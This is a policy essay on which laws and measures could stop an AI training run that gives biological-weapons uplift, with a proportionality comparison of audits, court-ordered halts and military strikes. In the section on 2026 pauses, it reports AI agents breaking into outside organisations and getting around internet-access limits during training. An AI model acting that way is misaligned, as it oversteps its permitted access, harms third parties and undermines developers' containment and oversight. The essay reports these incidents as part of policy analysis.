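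The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out the most relevant power. The Commission may ask a developer to meet its duties under the EU's AI Act, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. It may hold talks with the developer first but doesn't have to, so it could move fairly quickly in an emergency.

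Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model all concern its sale or supply in Europe, and Article 2 of the Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. But developers must notify the Commission of very large models even during training, and the Commission's guidelines treat the start of the main training run as the start of the model's lifecycle. The Commission can therefore question a developer closely about an unfinished model and could perhaps demand changes to its training, but the Act doesn't clearly let it stop the run. A company that never offered the model in Europe could probably ignore the Commission.

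The Commission's AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk also describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. Until it can, the Commission may have to rely on the company it is investigating for information about a model's biological abilities.

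### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Those risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no official can use the law to stop a training run or block a release.

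The published plan gives the state some power over a developer. If a company promised not to release a model with a certain biological ability and then released it, California could penalise it for breaking the promise. But a $1 million penalty is a thousandth of the cost of a $1 billion training run, and a company can replace its promise with a weaker one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works much like California's law. It requires faster reports, within 72 hours of an incident, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced most of that text with language modelled on California's.

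Illinois has a related law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, groups it with the other two. The bill would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of these laws.

### What Washington can do now

The federal government has no general power to license AI training. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, companies may let the government examine a new model for 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The scheme is voluntary and its tests concern hacking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no mandatory licence for the "development,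 publication, release, or distribution" of new models. A company would therefore not breach the order by refusing to show officials a model with dangerous biological abilities.

The government can act much faster through export controls, as it did against Anthropic ten days later. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company switched off both models that day. The department did not publish the letter, but according to Just Security its most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of these controls against a particular frontier model.

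Lawyers disagree about whether the June order was valid. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described the order's legal authority as plausible but the facts as unclear. An essay in the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that access to a model counts as an export under the department's rules. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress called the order a significant new use of export controls and questioned its basis.

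Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the order before Congress. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that access returned after the department lifted the controls. Lifting them did not settle the legal question.

A biological case might fit the statute better than hacking did, because biological weapons are weapons of mass destruction by any definition. The June order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so a similar order during training could disrupt a company that employs many foreign engineers. But a developer with only American staff could finish the run and keep the model in the United States. Export rules also generally exempt technology that its owner has made public, so they may be weakest against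 an open release.

### Bills that would reach training

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce halt training directly. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers, who would have 72 hours to report any model they thought posed such a risk.

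The bill's definition of catastrophic risk comes close to premise 1. It includes a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving help that is "not otherwise publicly available" with a biological weapon. Uplift requires a comparison with existing tools, and that wording includes one. However, an official might struggle to show that an unfinished, untested model presents an imminent risk.

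The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would not cover small biological models. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. ESM3, one of the larger protein models, took about a hundredth of that. An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, expressly named models designed to produce biological outputs but set the same threshold, so it would not have covered ESM3 either (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024).

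The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported its introduction in September. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies would then need government permission to develop advanced models. These rules would stop many general models with biological abilities, along with many that pose no biological danger.

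Accounts of a third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, differ on when officials could act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a power to act when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, which would be too late to prevent the first such incident.

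None of these bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee in September, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and must be reintroduced. But the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final law should contain, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

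### Britain's lack of a statute

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with the companies. Ministers can block some takeovers of AI and synthetic biology firms under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but this power does not cover training a model.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations in an emergency that is happening or about to happen. In theory, it could use them to close a laboratory within hours. It would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law might not be enough, and Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days. The government might be able to justify such regulations if it had evidence of a planned attack, but that would be much harder if a developer were carelessly training a model that somebody might misuse next year.

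### Lawsuits

Courts can act without a new statute. The most familiar claim is negligence, in which an injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. A defendant can be negligent even if it followed common industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat's owners for not carrying a working radio, although going without one was common. The paper concludes that voluntary AI safety standards already carry some legal force, because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

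In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. Take the invented model that adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, and suppose that safeguards costing $50 million a year would prevent a tenth of them. At $10 million a life, the safeguards would be worth $1 billion a year, so a developer that left them out would be negligent.

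The calculation is useful only after someone has been hurt. The victims would also have to trace the attack to the model and persuade the court that the attacker's crime did not relieve the developer of responsibility. Kierans and colleagues favour the approach used in nuclear power, where operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by outsiders. From 9 December 2026, European countries were due to apply a new product liability directive under which people injured by defective software need not prove negligence. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, and this exemption would cover many university tools.

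Courts can grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before harm occurs, but they want strong evidence first. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), an English paper maker tried to stop a neighbour from piling up chemical waste that might poison the river. The judge refused, partly because someone might find a way to make the waste harmless before it leaked. An AI developer could similarly argue that better safeguards would be ready before release. American federal courts require a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

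Private plaintiffs in federal court must also show that the danger to them is more than speculative. A man who feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth sued the US government to stop American involvement. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed his case because he had not shown a credible injury. People who fear a future epidemic have stronger scientific evidence, but they may still have trouble showing that one training run threatens them in particular.

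Public nuisance is more promising because a government lawyer can bring the claim on behalf of everyone. It covers unreasonable interference with public rights, such as health and safety. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court closed a chemical waste site before the disaster that experts feared, even though the site had state permits. One judge wrote that the more severe the possible harm, the less probable it should have to be before a court steps in. If other courts adopted that view, a state attorney general might be able to stop a training run. But the waste was already in the ground and dangerous in itself, whereas a model does harm only if somebody uses it. Courts have often rejected nuisance claims against gun makers for that reason.

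In the 1980s, campaigners won an injunction that stopped the University of California from releasing genetically altered bacteria outdoors until federal officials had properly assessed the environmental risks. They could do this because the experiment needed federal approval, and the law required officials to assess the risks before granting it. A privately funded training run needs no approval, so opponents have no such decision to challenge.

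The US government has also briefly stopped the publication of weapons information. In 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons, but no comparable American statute covers biological design. A developer that published a model's parameters might also claim free speech protection.

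### The Biological Weapons Convention

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, most countries have promised not to make biological weapons. Article I covers biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification, and the weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use them. A trained model is not a prohibited weapon, because it is not an agent or toxin and does not deliver one. A state that trained a model as part of a weapons programme would still breach the Convention, because Article I also bans developing such agents by any method.

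Article IV requires each state to prohibit and prevent forbidden development on its territory. This would oblige a government to stop a company that was training a model to build a weapon. It is much less clear that a government must stop a company that has no such purpose but takes too few precautions. The article doesn't mention tools that make weapons easier to develop, though an advocate could argue that preventing weapons includes controlling such tools.

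A state that believes another has breached the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine. The Council voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation within about a week, with only Russia and China in favour. The procedure can be quick, but its outcome depends on the Council's politics, and a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

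AI may also make complaints less reliable. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that states could use AI to hide forbidden work or to fabricate disease data and falsely accuse a rival. They recommend standards for restricting high-risk models and an enforceable system for responding to violations, neither of which the Convention has.

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, including those outside the Convention. States must outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or acquire biological weapons, and must control related materials. Under the resolution, these materials include technology that could help design such weapons, if a relevant treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. If governments added certain biological models to their control lists, there would be a good argument that the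 resolution required them to guard those models, but the argument is weak without such a listing.

The federal biological weapons statute puts the ban into American law. It punishes anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The government can also obtain an injunction against preparations for the crime. Such an injunction is probably the clearest existing legal means of stopping a training run in the United States, but it is available only if the developer means to make a weapon or help someone else make one. A company that knows only that some customer might misuse its model does not meet that test.

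### Whether states must regulate

Some lawyers argue that governments have a duty to regulate dangerous AI, even if no treaty mentions it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) bases this duty on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. It argues that this is a general principle of international law which, together with the human right to life, obliges states to act against the risk of human extinction from AI.

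The right to life is the strongest support for the argument. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated this right in a case about a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Experts had warned the authorities about the danger two years before the explosion. A government that ignored good evidence that a biological model was dangerous might similarly violate the right to life.

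The precautionary principle is less secure. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate its exact legal content. If any risk above zero created a duty to regulate, governments would have to regulate nearly everything, so the argument needs a minimum level of evidence. For biological weapons, that would probably mean evidence of material uplift.

Even if the duty exists, it falls on the developer's own government, which can choose how to meet it. Licensing, secure storage of parameters or controls on data might be enough. Other countries could use the duty to demand action through diplomacy or an international court with jurisdiction, but it would not give them authority over the developer.

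### What restrained developers in 2026

AI companies themselves imposed the longest interruptions to training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run.

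Anthropic's models had also breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Over the summer the company paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, and in November it announced that its next model would be delayed by at least six weeks. These pauses followed security and containment failures, and neither company said it had stopped because of a biological finding. The pauses show that a large developer can stop a run without collapsing, but not that it would stop for a biological danger, which might leave less obvious evidence than a break-in.

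The White House accord of September 2026 added few binding obligations for developers. According to the Associated Press, Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors who assess safety, and a company could leave it without breaking the law. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

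AI companies have supported binding rules on some points. Their leaders have called for compulsory DNA screening, which would create a legal barrier for attackers but would not limit training. Amodei has also proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. That use is already illegal wherever making such weapons is illegal, so the ban would add most if it came with inspections or duties for developers.

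### The run that nobody could stop

The table compares the main powers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Could it stop training? | Who can act? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not clearly; it can restrict release | European Commission | Weeks or months so far |
| California's SB 53 | No | State attorney general | After a violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | State attorney general | After a violation |
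| US export controls | Only indirectly, by limiting foreigners' access | Commerce Department | Hours |
| US biological weapons statute | Yes, if the purpose is a weapon | Justice Department | As fast as a court will hear it |
| Public nuisance | Possibly, with strong evidence of danger | Usually a government lawyer | Days for an urgent order, often years for a final one |

The largest gap concerns small biological models. Suppose a privately funded American laboratory trains a genome model on public data about human viruses. It uses a modest cluster, means no harm and plans to publish the parameters as soon as it finishes. The run is far below the thresholds in state law and in the FRONTIER Act. The EU's rules on general-purpose models probably don't cover it, export controls may not apply to freely published parameters, and the biological weapons statute requires a purpose the laboratory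 doesn't have. A nuisance claim would be novel and might well fail. If the laboratory depended on federal grants, its funder could at least threaten to withdraw the money.

Probably no government could lawfully force this laboratory to stop before it finished training, unless it used emergency powers that nobody has tested for this purpose. Foreign governments could only ask the US government to act. A large company training a general model for internal use would be almost as free in the United States, though it would have to report more.

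The law has a different gap when a state trains its own model. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses, and a government is unlikely to seek an injunction against its own programme. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids the work if its purpose is to make a weapon, but it has no inspectors to check that purpose.

A country with a working legislature can close these gaps for private laboratories by passing a statute, which would harm far fewer people than an attack, so the gaps don't make force necessary. The FRONTIER Act's temporary orders could serve as a template if Congress applied them to biological models based on their training data as well as their size. Until a legislature acts, officials who learn of such a run can do little more than ask the laboratory to wait.

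## Which measures would be proportionate

A new statute could let officials do more than ask a laboratory to wait. Legislators would then have to decide which measures to allow, and premise 5 requires any measure to be both necessary and proportionate. Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, points out that a war can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Many critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq thought it unnecessary, because United Nations inspectors could have dealt with any weapons that Saddam Hussein had.

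Hurka counts only some of a war's good effects in its favour, but nearly every kind of harm against it. Ending a recession, for example, does not make a war easier to justify. On this view, a government that shut down a foreign laboratory could not count the gain to its own AI companies as a benefit, but it would have to count the loss of medicines the laboratory would have produced.

He also counts something as an alternative only if it serves the same aim. The United States might have done more good by spending the cost of the 1991 Gulf War on aid to Africa, but that would not have freed Kuwait. Better DNA screening is therefore an alternative to halting a biological model, because it reduces the same danger, but buying malaria nets is not, however many lives they save.

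### A worked comparison

The number of deaths that a measure can be expected to avert is

*D* × *t* × *w*,

where *D* is the expected number of deaths a year from the model, *t* is the time gained in years and *w* is the chance that the measure works. Proportionality requires comparing this with the deaths that the measure itself can be expected to cause.

Suppose a court halts training of the hypothetical model that adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, and rivals release an equally dangerous model four months later, which is roughly how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The halt might fail, for instance because a thief has already copied the partly trained model. If it has an even chance of working, it prevents about 167 expected deaths (1,000 × 1/3 × 1/2).

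Halting a training run also delays useful research. Suppose the model would help scientists save 20 lives a month. A four-month halt would then result in 80 deaths that the model could have helped prevent, even if the halt did not reduce the danger.

An audit might delay the model by only half a month, and 10 people might die because of the delay. Suppose the audit has a 30 per cent chance of leading the developer to fix its safeguards well enough to remove the danger for the same four months. A military strike might be as likely to work as the court order, but if it also had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that killed one million people, it would add 10,000 expected deaths. All these figures are invented.

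| Measure | Chance of working | Deaths averted | Deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 30% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Court-ordered halt | 50% | 167 | 80 | 87 |
| Military strike | 50% | 167 | 10,080 | −9,913 |

The strike is far out of proportion, even without counting anyone killed in the building. Its expected benefit would match its expected harm only if the yearly chance of attack were near 0.6 per cent, about 60 times the 0.01 per cent assumed in this example. If the danger stayed the same, the chance of starting the war would have to be below about 1 in 11,500, and nobody can estimate the chance of a war that precisely.

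### Whether a milder measure is enough

Lazar (2012) argues in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* that the choice between two defensive measures depends on whether the extra protection from the more harmful one justifies the extra harm. Suppose a victim can shoot her attacker dead, with a 90 per cent chance of saving herself, or disarm him and break his rib, with a 50 per cent chance. Lazar rejects the simplest account of necessity, which requires the least harmful measure that could work, because it would require her to disarm him even if that had only a 10 per cent chance of success.

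By this test the court-ordered halt in the table is proportionate but narrowly unnecessary. Compared with the audit, it averts 67 more deaths and costs 70 more lives. A margin of three lives means nothing when the inputs are guesses, but the comparison does show which inputs matter:

- If the model would save fewer than about 229 lives a year through research, the halt does better than the audit. If it would save more than 500, the halt costs more lives than it saves.
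- If the developer refuses the audit or can't fix what the auditors find, the audit's chance of working falls towards zero and the halt becomes the better choice.
- If the developer plans to publish the parameters, an audit is useful only if someone can delay the release when the results are bad.

These calculations assume that officials have correctly identified a dangerous model. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments find it hard to observe foreign AI projects, and in the earlier example of a government watching 200 laboratories, about 85 per cent of those it flagged were harmless. If the same were true here, the halt would avert only about 25 deaths and the audit about 15. The halt would still cause 80 deaths and the audit 10, because delaying a harmless model holds up as much research as delaying a dangerous one. Only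 the audit would still avert more deaths than it caused, and it might also reveal whether the suspicion was correct.

Officials who act on a false suspicion haven't necessarily acted wrongly. Lazar judges necessity by the evidence a reasonable person would have had at the time. If a man shoots an attacker because he doesn't know about a hidden button that would have raised a barrier between them, he has not used unnecessary force. A government that halted a harmless model on good evidence could defend itself in the same way. Its defence would be much weaker if it could have inspected the model first but didn't.

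### The rest of the ladder

Protests and boycotts harm a developer's finances and reputation but are very unlikely to kill many people, so they are proportionate even when the evidence of danger is weak. However, they may achieve very little, especially against a university group with no customers to lose.

Liability is similarly easy to justify because it lets research continue and makes the developer pay only if somebody proves harm. But the threat of a lawsuit may not deter a developer that doesn't expect a court to trace an attack back to its model, so an audit or a halt may still be necessary.

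Licensing can have a much larger effect because it applies to rivals too. Suppose a licensing law requires good safeguards from every developer and has the same 30 per cent chance of working as the audit, but its protection lasts two years because no rival can release an unsafe substitute. It would avert 600 deaths. Even if it delayed the model's medical benefits by a year, causing 240 deaths, it would do far better than any measure in the table. However, legislatures take a long time to pass such a law, so it can't help with a run already under way.

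Enforcing a treaty can be as mild as an inspection or as harmful as a war. Limits on chips or trade resemble a cross-border licence, and the same formula applies. If treaty members bomb a data centre, the treaty doesn't change how many people might die, although it may make retaliation less likely if the target's allies have signed it.

Covert sabotage carries less risk of war than open attack, but probably still too much to be proportionate. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of starting the same war, it would cause 1,000 deaths in expectation, about six times as many as it would avert. Sabotage is also hard to justify as necessary if the saboteur has never shown its evidence to the developer's government, which might have stopped the run itself.

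### Whether rivals would make up the lost time

Yudkowsky's argument that rivals would replace any AI company that closed may not apply to biology. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he contrasts superintelligence with coal, where stopping one power station from being built means a little less carbon dioxide in the air, whatever happens elsewhere.

A biological model is more like the power station because it adds to the yearly chance of an attack that may never happen. A four-month halt therefore lowers the risk for those four months without raising it afterwards. This holds only if attackers can't easily find a substitute. If an equally capable model is already free to download, halting another developer gains almost no time. According to Lawfare, export controls probably couldn't stop people from adapting open models with public data, even if the controls delayed access to powerful computers.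 A halt is therefore most useful against the first developer to reach a dangerous ability, or the first that is about to publish it.

Delay can also give defenders time to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period before a new ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She points out that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Since nobody can stop the ability from spreading forever, she wants governments to use the time to build defences.

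Britain is already building some of those defences. It has developed a "Biothreats Radar" to improve early warning of disease and launched a consortium for microbial forensics, according to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*. Forensics could help investigators trace an attack. The Belfer Center hopes that such preparations will also discourage attackers through what it calls "deterrence by resilience", since they may not try if they doubt that an outbreak would spread.

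A four-month halt would be too short to build a DNA screening system from nothing. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for compulsory screening at institutions with federal research funding (Hopkins, *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*). The White House issued the policy 16 months later, and it doesn't take full effect until October 2027. A four-month halt could, however, delay a model due in August 2027 until after the policy takes full effect.

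The formula already includes part of this benefit, because a halt removes the model during the months when defences are weakest. The delay is worth more than the formula's estimate only if it prompts people to build defences faster than they otherwise would.

A broad halt could slow work on defences against biological threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, is building an AI platform to help produce vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, describes how the platform will combine data and tools for everything from tracking pathogens to designing a vaccine and applying for its approval. A ban on all biologically capable AI might delay this work, but a halt on one careless laboratory probably wouldn't.

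### What force does besides stopping a run

The strike in the table looks bad because of the risk of war, but it might increase the biological danger even if no war followed. If the target country restarted the project in secret with worse safeguards, and this raised the danger by a fifth for a year, it would cause 200 expected deaths, more than the 167 that the strike averted. Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the Osirak attack shows that this reaction is plausible.

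A country could also retaliate by refusing to share information about disease. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization because it feared it would not be able to afford the vaccines developed from them. A country whose laboratory had been bombed would have a much stronger grievance, and other countries might learn about its next outbreak too late.

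Force also makes it harder to correct a mistake about the model. A court can order a developer to stop training but let it keep its data, staff and unfinished model, so work can resume if the suspicion proves false. An attack could destroy years of medical research along with the model, and it could kill the scientists.

### Threats against nuclear powers

In his 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large AI training runs. Critics reply that threatening a nuclear power itself risks catastrophe and probably wouldn't work.

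Suppose China told the United States to close its leading AI company within six months or see its data centres bombed. American leaders would probably think China was bluffing, and they would fear that giving in would invite further demands. They might speed up the company's work and move it somewhere better protected. At the deadline, China would have to either back down, having made the problem worse, or attack a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. A coalition of countries would face the same choice with a nuclear power that refused to join its treaty.

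The critics also think the threat is unnecessary, because if most governments were frightened enough of AI to risk nuclear war, they would be willing to impose sanctions, cut off supplies of chips and spend heavily on safety. A policy of bombing secret data centres would also give someone who wanted a war a reason to fabricate evidence of a secret data centre.

Yudkowsky's answer, to accept a smaller risk of nuclear war, can make sense for someone who is nearly certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because the attack in the invented example kills 10 million people and a nuclear war could kill more than 100 million. At that toll, a 1 in 600,000 chance of starting a nuclear war would cancel out the 167 deaths that the strike averts.

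### Triggers agreed in advance

Officials who choose their criteria during an alarm may overreact or wait too long. In October 2026 Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, called for specific triggers, each paired with an action before a crisis begins. He described a night in 2023 when he learned that H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to tell the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread from person to person as the sign of a possible pandemic. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting.

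He proposes three warning signs for AI and biology:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. Panjabi pairs this with independent testing of models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. He pairs this with tools for marking and tracing the output of biological design systems.
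- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. He pairs this with wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers.

He leaves out the case of a model answering a dangerous question, because an answer alone does not show that the user could use it in a laboratory.

These are sensible things to watch for, but the paired actions come rather late. Without independent tests, outsiders may never learn that a novice has received expert-level help, and without tracing tools a supplier may not recognise an AI-generated sequence. Governments should therefore have both in place before the warning signs appear. None of Panjabi's actions would stop a training run, so a government that wanted to use the higher steps of the ladder would need further triggers. They might look like this:

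| Evidence | Step it could support |
|---|---|
| A developer plans to train on data about dangerous pathogens | Questions about its data, security and plans for release |
| Independent tests suggest material uplift | A compulsory audit and better safeguards before release |
| Tests confirm material uplift, and the developer will neither postpone an open release nor protect the parameters from theft | A temporary court-ordered halt |
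| Someone is using a model to prepare an attack | Arrests, seizure of materials and withdrawal of the model where possible |
| A state is training a model for its weapons programme | Sanctions and a complaint to the UN Security Council |

Experts at a workshop held alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris strongly supported "if-then" rules of this kind, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. They also wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with measurable risks.

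Someone still has to choose the triggers and decide when a developer has reached one. Companies usually learn about dangerous abilities long before governments do, but they have often been reluctant to restrict products that make money. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* calls for a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The forum could set the criteria, and a regulator or court, which has no stake in the product, could apply them to particular companies.

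Triggers based on test results give developers a reason to avoid testing. A regulator could therefore treat a refusal to test as grounds for an audit. It should be more cautious about halting a training run because a developer has reported no results, since a small laboratory may not know how to run the tests.

### What a favourable sum leaves open

If the hypothetical model caused 100,000 expected deaths a year, the strike would avert about 16,700 and cause about 10,100, so attacking would reduce expected deaths overall. But most of the people killed in any resulting war would have had nothing to do with the model. Nobody would have asked them whether they accepted a 1 per cent chance of war, so they would have the same complaint against the attacking government that outsiders have against the developer.

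Hurka gives more weight to harm that an act directly causes than to the good it produces. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, likewise argues that a defender may harm innocent bystanders only to prevent a substantially greater harm. In one of his cases, a rescuer can save 100 people from ten murderers either by killing all ten, which has a 99 per cent chance of saving everyone, or by killing one, which is certain to save everyone but also kills two bystanders. McMahan thinks the rescuer should kill the ten. A government may similarly have to choose a court order over a missile, even if the missile is a little more likely to stop the training run.

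McMahan doesn't say how much greater the prevented harm must be. If a government had to avert five deaths for each bystander it was expected to kill, the strike in the example would be proportionate only if the yearly chance of an attack were at least about 3 per cent, five times the original break-even point. Some people think no number of averted deaths would justify killing a bystander.

The formula is also easy to abuse, because a large enough danger can outweigh almost any doubt about the evidence. *The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) quotes the US government's argument before the Iraq war that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. The invaders found no stockpiles of the weapons they had feared. A government that wants to act against a developer can justify doing so by raising *D*,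 so someone outside that government should check where the figure comes from.

The formula also leaves out who is acting. In Hurka's account of just war theory, a war with the best possible outcome can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause or if a body without the authority to do so declares it. An arsonist and a judge could both calculate that stopping a training run would save 87 lives, but the judge has to hear the developer's side before ordering it stopped, and a higher court can overturn the order.
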